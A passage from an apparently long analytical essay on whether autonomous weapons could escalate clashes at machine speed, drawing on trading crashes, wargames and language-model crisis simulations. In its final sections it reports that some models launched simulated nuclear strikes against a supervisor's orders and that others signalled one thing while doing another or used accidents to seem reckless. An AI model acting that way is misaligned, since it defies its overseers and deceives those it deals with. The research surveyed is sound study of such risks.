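If the book's price started at about $135, its climb took 51 daily cycles, or just over seven weeks. At two seconds per cycle, it would have taken 102 seconds. People had a whole day to react to each change but did not look, so speed was not the problem here, and slow cycles protect only those who are paying attention. The case is good evidence that two reasonable rules can combine into a runaway loop. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because nobody bought the book at those prices, and a price can keep rising long after a patrol would have run out of missiles.

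### What raises and lowers the gain

Each side's contribution to the loop gain is the number of its weapons that detect an engagement, multiplied by the chance that each treats it as an attack and by the number of shots each then fires in reply. If four boats detect an engagement, each has a 25% chance of responding, and a response is one shot, that side contributes 1. The loop gain is the product of the two sides' contributions, so if both sides are like this, it is also 1. Raising the chance to 30% on both sides raises each contribution to 1.2 and the loop gain to 1.44.

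Ambiguous warnings raise the chance of a response. A boat that turns sharply may be attacking or avoiding a fishing net, or its rudder may have jammed. Broad rules of self-defence raise that chance further by allowing a side to fire first. Scharre reports that in 2003 an American pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because its radar had locked onto his aircraft.

People can follow vague instructions that are hard to write as code. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre gives the example of telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. A person may not know exactly what that means, but will understand that some provocations are better ignored. He is unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do.

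The risk of losing weapons before they can be used can raise the number of shots in each reply. If a swarm's software predicts that the swarm will be destroyed on the ground or in the water, it may launch everything available. Altmann and Sauer expect this pressure when two swarms operate close together in a crisis. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson is particularly concerned about such situations between nuclear-armed powers.

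Distance lowers the loop gain by reducing the number of weapons that can take part. If the two patrols spread out so that only two boats detect each engagement, each side's contribution falls from 1 to 0.5 and the loop gain falls to 0.25. A long flight time gives the defender a chance to check a warning before responding. Small magazines limit the total number of shots, since a boat with one missile cannot fire back twice.

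Orders to hold fire have the largest effect. If one side never returns fire, the loop gain is zero whatever the other side does. This would be a lot to ask of a crew, but an uncrewed boat can take the first hit without anyone aboard being killed. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that supporters of autonomous weapons argue this on the grounds that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation. The argument is good for cheap boats on patrol but less convincing for boats that guard a crewed ship, where people could die if the response is delayed.

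### Why a skirmish may not become a war

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write that they know of no accidental war, and that accidents have often increased tensions between countries without leading to escalation. They cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*. But they accept that states have sometimes escalated without intending to. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for example because of a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not realise that it is crossing an opponent's red line.

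One side may read the other's error as an attack, but that need not widen the conflict. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Washington called it an accident, but Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate, according to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. The incident did not lead to a wider war.

The best reply is that people set the pace in nearly all of these cases. Petrov dismissed one of several false alarms during the Cold War, and a training tape set off another. Altmann and Sauer note that staff had time to check the alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. These cases are therefore a poor guide to exchanges without such delays. However, this reply makes the flash war argument hard to test, since it excludes most of the history that might count against the argument.

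A second objection is that political leaders would still control the most important steps. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes mainly about nuclear weapons, but much of his reasoning applies more widely. Leaders do not like to limit their own options in a crisis. Militaries want weapons that work and prefer to keep control of them, so they have reasons to test software strictly and to keep it away from the most serious decisions. Automation could even give leaders more time to think by detecting a launch sooner.

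After a border clash between machines, governments could still exchange messages, blame a fault and withdraw the remaining boats. This is a good reason to doubt that machines could escalate a clash into a general war on their own. But the option to withdraw does little to prevent the clash itself, and leaders would have to decide whether to take it after losing many vessels, with little reliable information about why they were lost.

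Users' wish for control may also be weakest when the weapons are new. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first expect too much of a technology, later trust it too little, and ideally come to judge it accurately. Early overconfidence makes them less likely to look for errors. He concludes that the evidence cannot yet settle how AI will affect nuclear stability and that there are sound arguments on both sides.

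Flight time is another limit, because faster decisions matter little if weapons take a long time to arrive. The table adds flight time, based on assumed weapon speeds, to a decision time of two seconds for software or 60 seconds for a person.

| Weapon and distance | Flight time | Time to impact, software decides | Time to impact, person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 600 m/s over 3 km | 5 s | 7 s | 65 s |
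| Missile at 300 m/s over 90 km | 300 s | 302 s | 360 s |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1,800 s | 1,802 s | 1,860 s |

Automation makes the response about nine times faster at three kilometres, but it cuts the response time by 16% at 90 kilometres and by only 3% for the ballistic missile.

Flight time reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a weapon can respond to a launch before anything lands. Over 90 kilometres, the defender has up to five minutes to check the warning and usually gains little by replying in the first two seconds unless its own missiles are the target. Lasers, jamming and cyberattacks take effect almost at once, so flight time offers no protection against them. These overlap with the areas in which Work was willing to let machines decide.

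### Whether lost drones provoke less

States may also care less about losing machines than about losing people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did nothing visible in return. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this difference by running the same crisis game several times with national security professionals, changing only whether the American aircraft that an opponent shot down had a crew. He then checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers. The findings supported what he calls remote-controlled restraint, in which losing a drone gives decision-makers less reason to weaken the opponent or prove their resolve, and makes them less angry, than losing a crewed aircraft.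 He writes in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that drones can contribute to less escalation and more stable crises.

The game had the advantage of changing only the crew, whereas real incidents always differ in other ways too. But the players knew it was a game. It is also unclear whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as the participants did, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019).

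Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, describe a survey experiment that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran in 2016. Half of the respondents read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft. According to CNAS's *Proliferated Drones*, 23% of the American public would support shooting down one of an opponent's aircraft if the opponent shot down their country's drone, compared with 64% if the lost aircraft had a person on board. But more people would also support shooting down an opponent's drone in disputed territory (72%) than a crewed aircraft (45%).

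These two effects work against each other. If the percentages were the chances that a state would act, an intruding drone would lead to a shootdown and then a retaliatory shootdown 17% of the time (0.72 × 0.23), compared with 29% for a crewed aircraft (0.45 × 0.64). Each drone flight would be less likely to escalate this way, but drones would lead to more retaliatory shootdowns overall if states sent them more than about 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft. The exact figure means little because opinion polls are a crude substitute for government decisions. But Lin-Greenberg does expect states to use drones more readily. He writes in a book, described in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

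The article in The Forge argues that this readiness is a moral hazard, in which people take greater risks because they do not bear the consequences. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike in response, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. Lin-Greenberg cites the same incident as evidence of restraint, quoting Trump's remark that "We had nobody in the drone". Both readings are plausible, since the lack of a crew may have made Iran more willing to shoot and Trump less willing to carry out the strike.

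On 10 February 2018, an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot down the drone and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened.

The Forge treats this as a case of uncontrolled escalation that began with a drone. But the case is weak evidence against Lin-Greenberg, because Israel was responding to an intrusion rather than to the loss of its own drone, and part of the escalation followed the loss of a crewed jet. The case also qualifies the premise that nobody can stop two opponents, since a powerful third country sometimes can if the fighting lasts long enough for it to act.

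All of this evidence concerns people deciding how to respond. An officer who hears that nobody died can choose not to retaliate, but an autonomous boat returns fire whenever its rules permit, whether or not the attacker has killed anyone. Restraint over lost drones is therefore more likely to keep a clash from becoming a war than to prevent the clash, unless designers write the same restraint into the software.

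### Where the argument holds best

The flash war argument is strongest for close encounters between uncrewed forces in a crisis, before either government has decided to fight. The two imagined sea patrols are one example, and rival drones following each other over a contested island are another. Missiles arrive within seconds, each side is looking for signs of attack, and nobody is there to radio the other side before firing. With a gain above 1, the patrols could destroy each other before headquarters understood the first report.

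Escalation between opposing weapons matters less in a war already at full intensity, because when both armies attack every target they can find, one more attack provokes few that would not have happened anyway. The absence of a flash war in Ukraine is therefore only limited reassurance about a future crisis between forces still trying to avoid a fight.

The argument that opposing weapons drive each other to escalate is weakest for a direct exchange of nuclear missiles. Warning times are longer, and Horowitz argues that states confident of being able to retaliate after a first strike have little reason to automate dangerously. An indirect route to nuclear use is easier to imagine. Some countries run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, so a fast conventional clash could damage both. Leaders who expect to lose such a clash within minutes might also adopt riskier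 nuclear plans in advance, such as launching on warning or letting local commanders decide to fire.

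## What crashes among trading algorithms show

Rival trading programs have reacted to each other at machine speed for years, with real money at stake, and have left detailed records of what they did. Their best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell 5 to 6% in under five minutes and then mostly recovered. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint staff report on it that September.

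### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders buy and sell it electronically on a Chicago exchange, and each contract was then worth about $55,000. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's chronology at length.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and finished in about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell the same number, using traders and software that also took price and time into account.

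High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades thousands of times a day, bought many of the first contracts. These firms keep their holdings small, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts while the fund's program was also selling. The price fell about 3% during that time.

Other buyers became scarce, and the high-frequency traders started passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Because the fund's program measured only volume, those trades allowed it to sell another 2,430 contracts (9% of 27,000) over the next minute, although hardly anyone new was buying.

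The volume rule alone could have caused a runaway loop only if each contract the fund sold changed hands more than 11 times within a minute. Otherwise, 9% of the resulting volume would not exceed the original sale. Even without such a loop, the rule sped up the selling at a bad moment.

By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to a document on the SEC website from CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price fell 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in about half a second in the last moments of the crash. The last six points took five milliseconds. The final sales came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale lowered the price and could set off the next stop order.

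A safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to prevent chains of stop orders from moving the price more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange carried out none of them. It then restarted trading with an auction. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. Five seconds is less than a third of the 16 seconds in the favourable time budget for halting a swarm. People had no time to work out what was happening, so if the pause stopped the crash, it did so by breaking the chain of orders and bringing buyers and sellers together in one auction.

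The fall had already spread to shares because some traders were buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares at the same time. Many firms' programs automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, and staff had to check whether the data were right before restarting them. With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids of a penny, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, for example, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

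Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. According to the SEC, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades after the markets closed. The SEC at first counted 286 affected securities, but the joint report later put the number at 326. An investor who had sold a share at half its 2:40 price got nothing back, because a 50% loss was below the 60% threshold.

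### The dispute over causes

The seller was Waddell & Reed, an investment company in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the company's defence that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such orders easily. The daily total is a poor comparison, because the program sold about 35,000 of the contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause.

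A better defence of the program is that it sold the other 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, mostly while prices were rising. Its selling rule helped cause a crash when buyers were scarce, but did little visible harm a few minutes later, after buyers had returned.

The regulators' joint report gives the fund's order and the thin market a larger role in the crash than the high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless writes that the regulators found these traders' algorithms to be the primary drivers. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction that day and on the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts, and classified 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders. As prices fell, these 16 accounts bought and sold in the same pattern as on the previous days, and their share of trading was 29%, down from 34%.

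The high-frequency traders' combined holdings were also too small to absorb the selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while in the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The high-frequency traders may still have contributed to the crash, because they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, just as the price dropped sharply. Kirilenko and colleagues do not draw causal conclusions from this, since prices and holdings affect each other.

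This finding is more worrying for weapons than a malfunction would have been. The high-frequency programs seem to have worked as designed, and a test of any one of them on the previous three days would probably have found nothing wrong. The crash was therefore close to an emergent failure, although the fund's rule was poorly designed for selling so much at once.

In 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, or misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, puts his alleged profits at $40 million. The CFTC alleged in its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, that his activity had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish that he had caused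 the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did. They analysed the E-mini's order book, the list of orders waiting for a match, to the millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had almost no relation to how the price moved next. But the researchers had no access to the traders' software, so they could not rule out that some program was watching those orders and left the market because of them.

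Like the joint report, they attribute the crash to a large, carelessly executed order in an unsettled market. They compared it with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. The E-mini followed a similar path that afternoon but did not plunge, so fast, heavy trading was evidently not enough to cause a crash.

They are less sure that the pause ended the crash. During the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. Because the labels appeared shortly after the pause, the timing alone doesn't show which of the two caused the recovery, and the pause may have been necessary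 but not sufficient.

### Knight Capital's faulty server

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and on the eighth server the setting switched that function on again. The server then kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

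Knight's staff were at work throughout but could not find the cause. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. The exchanges later cancelled trades in only six stocks.

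Knight Capital's losses came from an ordinary software failure. The firm could have found it by checking that all eight servers ran the same code, and the losses stopped growing once the firm stopped sending orders. No comparable check would have revealed the flash crash in advance, because no single firm had all the programs involved.

The nearest military equivalent is a swarm in which one drone has missed an update. Knight's experience also suggests that halting a swarm could take far longer than the time budget allows. The budget gives an operator seven seconds to understand the problem, but Knight's engineers had 45 minutes, knew their own system, and still made the problem worse.

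### Price jumps too fast to follow

Crashes on the scale of 2010 are rare, but much smaller and faster price jumps are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 of them in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, a dozen or more on an average trading day. They counted a jump if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They argue that falls lasting less than 650 milliseconds and rises lasting less than 950 belong to a separate phase of the market in which only machines interact.

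This argument is weaker because one large order can produce such a jump without any other program reacting. If a large sell order uses up all the buy orders near the current price, the price falls step by step until the order is complete. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied such jumps in the four most volatile months of the same period. They blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges, especially a type of order that can sweep through one exchange's prices without a check for better prices elsewhere.

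A more recent paper, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), also points to a shortage of orders. It compared jumps from different years and found that liquidity, the supply of orders ready to trade, played a dominant role in causing them. The count of jumps is therefore good evidence that prices often move too fast for anyone to intervene, but weak evidence that algorithms often trigger each other.

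### A crash without a common halt

On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. According to the data firm CoinGlass, in about a day exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. A trader who borrows to bet on a rising price leaves collateral with the exchange. If the price falls too far, the exchange's software automatically sells the position, which lowers the price further and can force more sales.

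Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges, and nobody had the power to halt trading on all of them. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, though it stayed close to a dollar on other exchanges. The forced sales slowed once the riskiest bets were gone and buyers had returned.

This crash resembles combat more than the 2010 crash does in one respect, because it had no common halt. It suggests that a loop of automatic reactions can stop on its own, though with heavy losses. It is weaker evidence about hidden strategies, since exchanges publish many of their rules for forced sales and a political announcement started the fall.

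### What weapons and trading algorithms have in common

Trading algorithms and autonomous weapons can both act faster than people can follow, but a trade takes effect as soon as the exchange matches two orders, while a weapon has to reach its target. In the five milliseconds of the E-mini's final six-point drop, a missile flying at 600 metres per second would travel three metres. An exchange of missiles is therefore much slower than a market crash, but it can still be over before an operator understands what is happening.

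Trading algorithms and autonomous weapons also both react to opponents whose instructions they cannot read, but on this point the comparison with markets understates the danger. E-mini traders do not know who placed an order, but they can see the prices and quantities of orders up to ten price steps above and below the last trade. An armed boat has only the data from its sensors, which an enemy is trying to mislead. After a crash, regulators can match every trade to an account, but after a clash at sea each government would have only its own logs and might not share them.

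Similar designs can make rivals react in the same way at the same time. The high-frequency traders of 2010 all kept their holdings small, so none was willing to hold what the others were selling. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, found that such traders usually steadied the price when one share moved sharply, but mostly added to the pressure on prices when several shares did so at once. Opposing weapons may be similar even if their makers have never met, because engineers on both sides want to protect their own vessels and may program their weapons to treat the same radar signal as an attack.

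The closest parallel between market crashes and clashes among autonomous weapons is feedback. Stop orders triggered sales when prices fell, which pushed prices down further, much as return fire provokes more fire. In both cases, the loop gain, or how strongly each reaction provokes the next, determines whether the reaction grows. In a simulation, Aldrich and colleagues found that the likelihood of a market crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who take up other people's orders to slower investors who trade on what they think a share is worth. Replacing crewed boats with autonomous ones on a disputed boundary could shift the balance in a similar way, because fewer participants would stop to ask what an incident means.

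### Differences that make weapons more dangerous

An exchange receives every order, so it can detect a dangerous pattern and halt all trading at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that combat has no such central control. That is true between enemies, but weapons on the same side usually have a common commander, who can do some of what an exchange does.

| | Futures exchange in 2010 | Friendly weapons under one command | Opposing weapons |
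|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees every action? | The exchange | The commander, if data links work | Nobody |
| Who can halt everyone? | The exchange, automatically | The commander, if the order gets through | Nobody |
| Can anyone undo the result? | For some trades | No | No |

The lessons of 2010 therefore apply more directly to fratricide than to a flash war. A commander who paused firing, as the exchange paused trading, could have stopped a series of mistaken attacks like the *Gettysburg*'s, but could not have brought back the first jet. The exchanges, by contrast, cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash, which made it look milder than it would have if every loss had been final.

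Markets also have participants who profit from ending a fall. When a sound company's shares drop to half their normal price, investors with cash have a reason to buy, which pushes the price back up. Nobody near two fighting patrols has a comparable reason to stop the fight, since each side gains from destroying more of the other's boats.

Sarao faced prison for sending false signals to a market, but deception is a normal part of war, and the law of war allows armies to use decoys and fake radio traffic. An autonomous weapon will probably meet far more false signals than a trading program does, some of them designed to make it fire. If the government was right about Sarao, one person with modest resources can disturb a very large automated system. Ordinary orders in an unsettled market are enough to do this without any deception, if Aldrich and colleagues were right.

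Traders also get far more practice than militaries do. Firms and regulators can study thousands of small price jumps from just a few years of trading, and most of those jumps cost little. Opposing militaries rarely let their weapons interact in peacetime, and even one engagement can sink a vessel or kill someone. Militaries may therefore face their first serious failure before they have learned much from smaller ones.

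### Differences that make weapons safer

Programs that stop trading can make a market crash worse. In May 2010, many firms' programs stopped trading to protect their owners, and prices collapsed because too few buyers remained. In contrast, a patrol boat that stops firing reduces escalation because it lowers the loop gain.

Trading in the E-mini market lacked the limits that small ammunition magazines and distance put on an exchange of fire. High-frequency traders could pass the same contracts back and forth thousands of times in a few seconds, and thousands of accounts anywhere in the world could join in.

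These advantages are weaker for air defences. A battery that holds fire during a real missile attack leaves the people it defends unprotected, much as a dealer who withdraws leaves sellers without a buyer. Commanders will therefore be reluctant to let a battery pause automatically.

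## What escalation simulations have found

Market crashes show automated systems reacting to each other, but they don't involve weapons or governments, so researchers also study simulated crises that include both. In some simulations, people play the governments and decide how to use their automated forces. In others, language models, the technology behind chatbots, make the decisions, and researchers record them.

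### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes the best-known game with human players. The game is set in a future where China dominates East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All of them have AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could lead to machine-speed escalation.

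China left many decisions to AI but kept crews on its ships and submarines. On the other side, the United States and Japan mostly let people decide and sent uncrewed machines to the front. The Japan-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists the moves in order.

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
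2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China merely watched.
3. On its AI's direction, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
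5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The Americans said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

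Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much, and that is roughly what happened until the submarine sank. After that, she says, it was "a different game". The sequence fits Lin-Greenberg's view that drones add rungs to the escalation ladder. China may have seen attacks on an empty cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft as low-risk, but they led to an attack on a crewed submarine.

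RAND concluded that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk, and least likely when people make the decisions and machines are at risk. However, the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, which could tempt a military to abandon it. To signal resolve, players also changed how autonomous their systems were, which means a government might threaten an opponent by no longer letting humans set the pace.

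RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the Sasakawa account of the game contains little evidence of this. The blockade caused trouble because the Americans could not tell what it was for, and the allies sank the submarine only after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The game is better evidence that people misread a rival's software than that the software acts too fast for them to keep up.

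It was also only one game, so it could reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked but not how likely that route is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or settled the crisis earlier. The machines in such a game do what the designers and players imagine they would do, so their surprising behaviour depends partly on those people's assumptions. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games.

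### Language models take the players' seats

Researchers can run the same crisis many times with software, which they can rarely do with human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of eight imaginary nations. Each turn, the models chose actions for their nations from a list that ranged from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. The researchers then scored each nation's actions for escalation, weighting violent and nuclear acts far more heavily than posturing.

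*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a simulation study in which all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Some of the increases were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear acts were rare outliers in most models. Because the escalation score weights those acts so heavily, a few extreme runs can raise the average a lot.

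These models are long out of date, but Fujimoto and Benz also describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 newer ones. Some of the newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

A high escalation score means little unless people would have scored lower in the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same crisis between the United States and China, which lasted two moves and had no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. These results are mixed and concern models from 2024 or earlier, but most later studies have no human players for comparison.

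*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the choice of targets rather than grand strategy. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models, set in three regions, and counted how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test limited to the opening turns would have made all three models look safer than they were.

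### Payne's nuclear crises

The most discussed games of 2026 are from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models read only verbal descriptions of these actions, but Payne gave each a number for his analysis:

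- 125 or more: nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations
- 450 or more: use of tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield
- 850 or more: threats of strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland
- 1,000: all-out nuclear war

The numbers rank the actions and do not measure damage, so 900 is not twice as bad as 450.

Each model took part 14 times, counting both seats when it played itself. The table shows how far each one escalated and how often it beat the others.

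| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

King's College London reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic threats in 76%. The only game that stayed below tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself.

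The 95% figure may overstate the share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne's scale ranks the threat of a strategic strike above the use of a tactical weapon, so a side could apparently pass 450 by making such a threat without firing anything. Claude once described a strategic threat as a way to apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". It is safer to read the 95% as the share of games that became extremely dangerous.

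In about 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight conciliatory actions on the scale, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. They sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline in their scenario, although play stopped after 40 turns. The other twelve had one. Claude's median peak, the highest escalation level it reached in a typical game, was about 850 with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. At 175 a state is posturing with its nuclear forces, while 900 lies between a threat of strategic strikes and a final nuclear warning.

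GPT-5.2 had been the most restrained player. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats, predicted that it would stop short of nuclear weapons. On the next turn GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. In a safety test without a deadline, GPT-5.2 would have passed as cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every open-ended game against another model.

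The finding has two weaknesses. GPT-5.2's medians rest on only six appearances without a deadline and eight with one. The scenarios also differed in subject. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly faced crises about alliances and shifting power, while several of the deadline scenarios involved fear of a first strike or regime survival. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios, but testing this properly would require running the same crisis with and without a time limit.

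These deadlines limited the number of turns and left the models as much time to consider each move as before, so they also had nothing to do with machine speed. Waiting became riskier because a side that was losing near the end had few turns left before its defeat became final. The result is relevant to the pressure on weapons to fire before an enemy destroys them, but much less relevant to the loss of human pacing.

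### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only that model. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games.

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars by escalating the actions it had chosen, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war on purpose, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

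The accidents resemble the stray boat in the imagined sea patrols, because the other side cannot tell an unintended act from an intended one. Some models tried to use their own accidents to their advantage rather than simply explain them as mistakes, reasoning that the opponent might now think them reckless and back down.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of moves at 450 or above. If most nuclear moves draw an equal or stronger reply, a single accident can lead both sides to escalate much further. But the percentages do not give a loop gain, because they measure how often opponents de-escalated, not how many further attacks each attack provoked.

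### The same question without the game

A much larger study, by contrast, found that models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

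Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from repetition. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A model that looks safe on a single question can therefore be fairly dangerous in a long crisis. But 47% is only half of Payne's figure, so something else about his games must have made the models escalate more, such as the opponent's moves or the way the scenarios defined winning.

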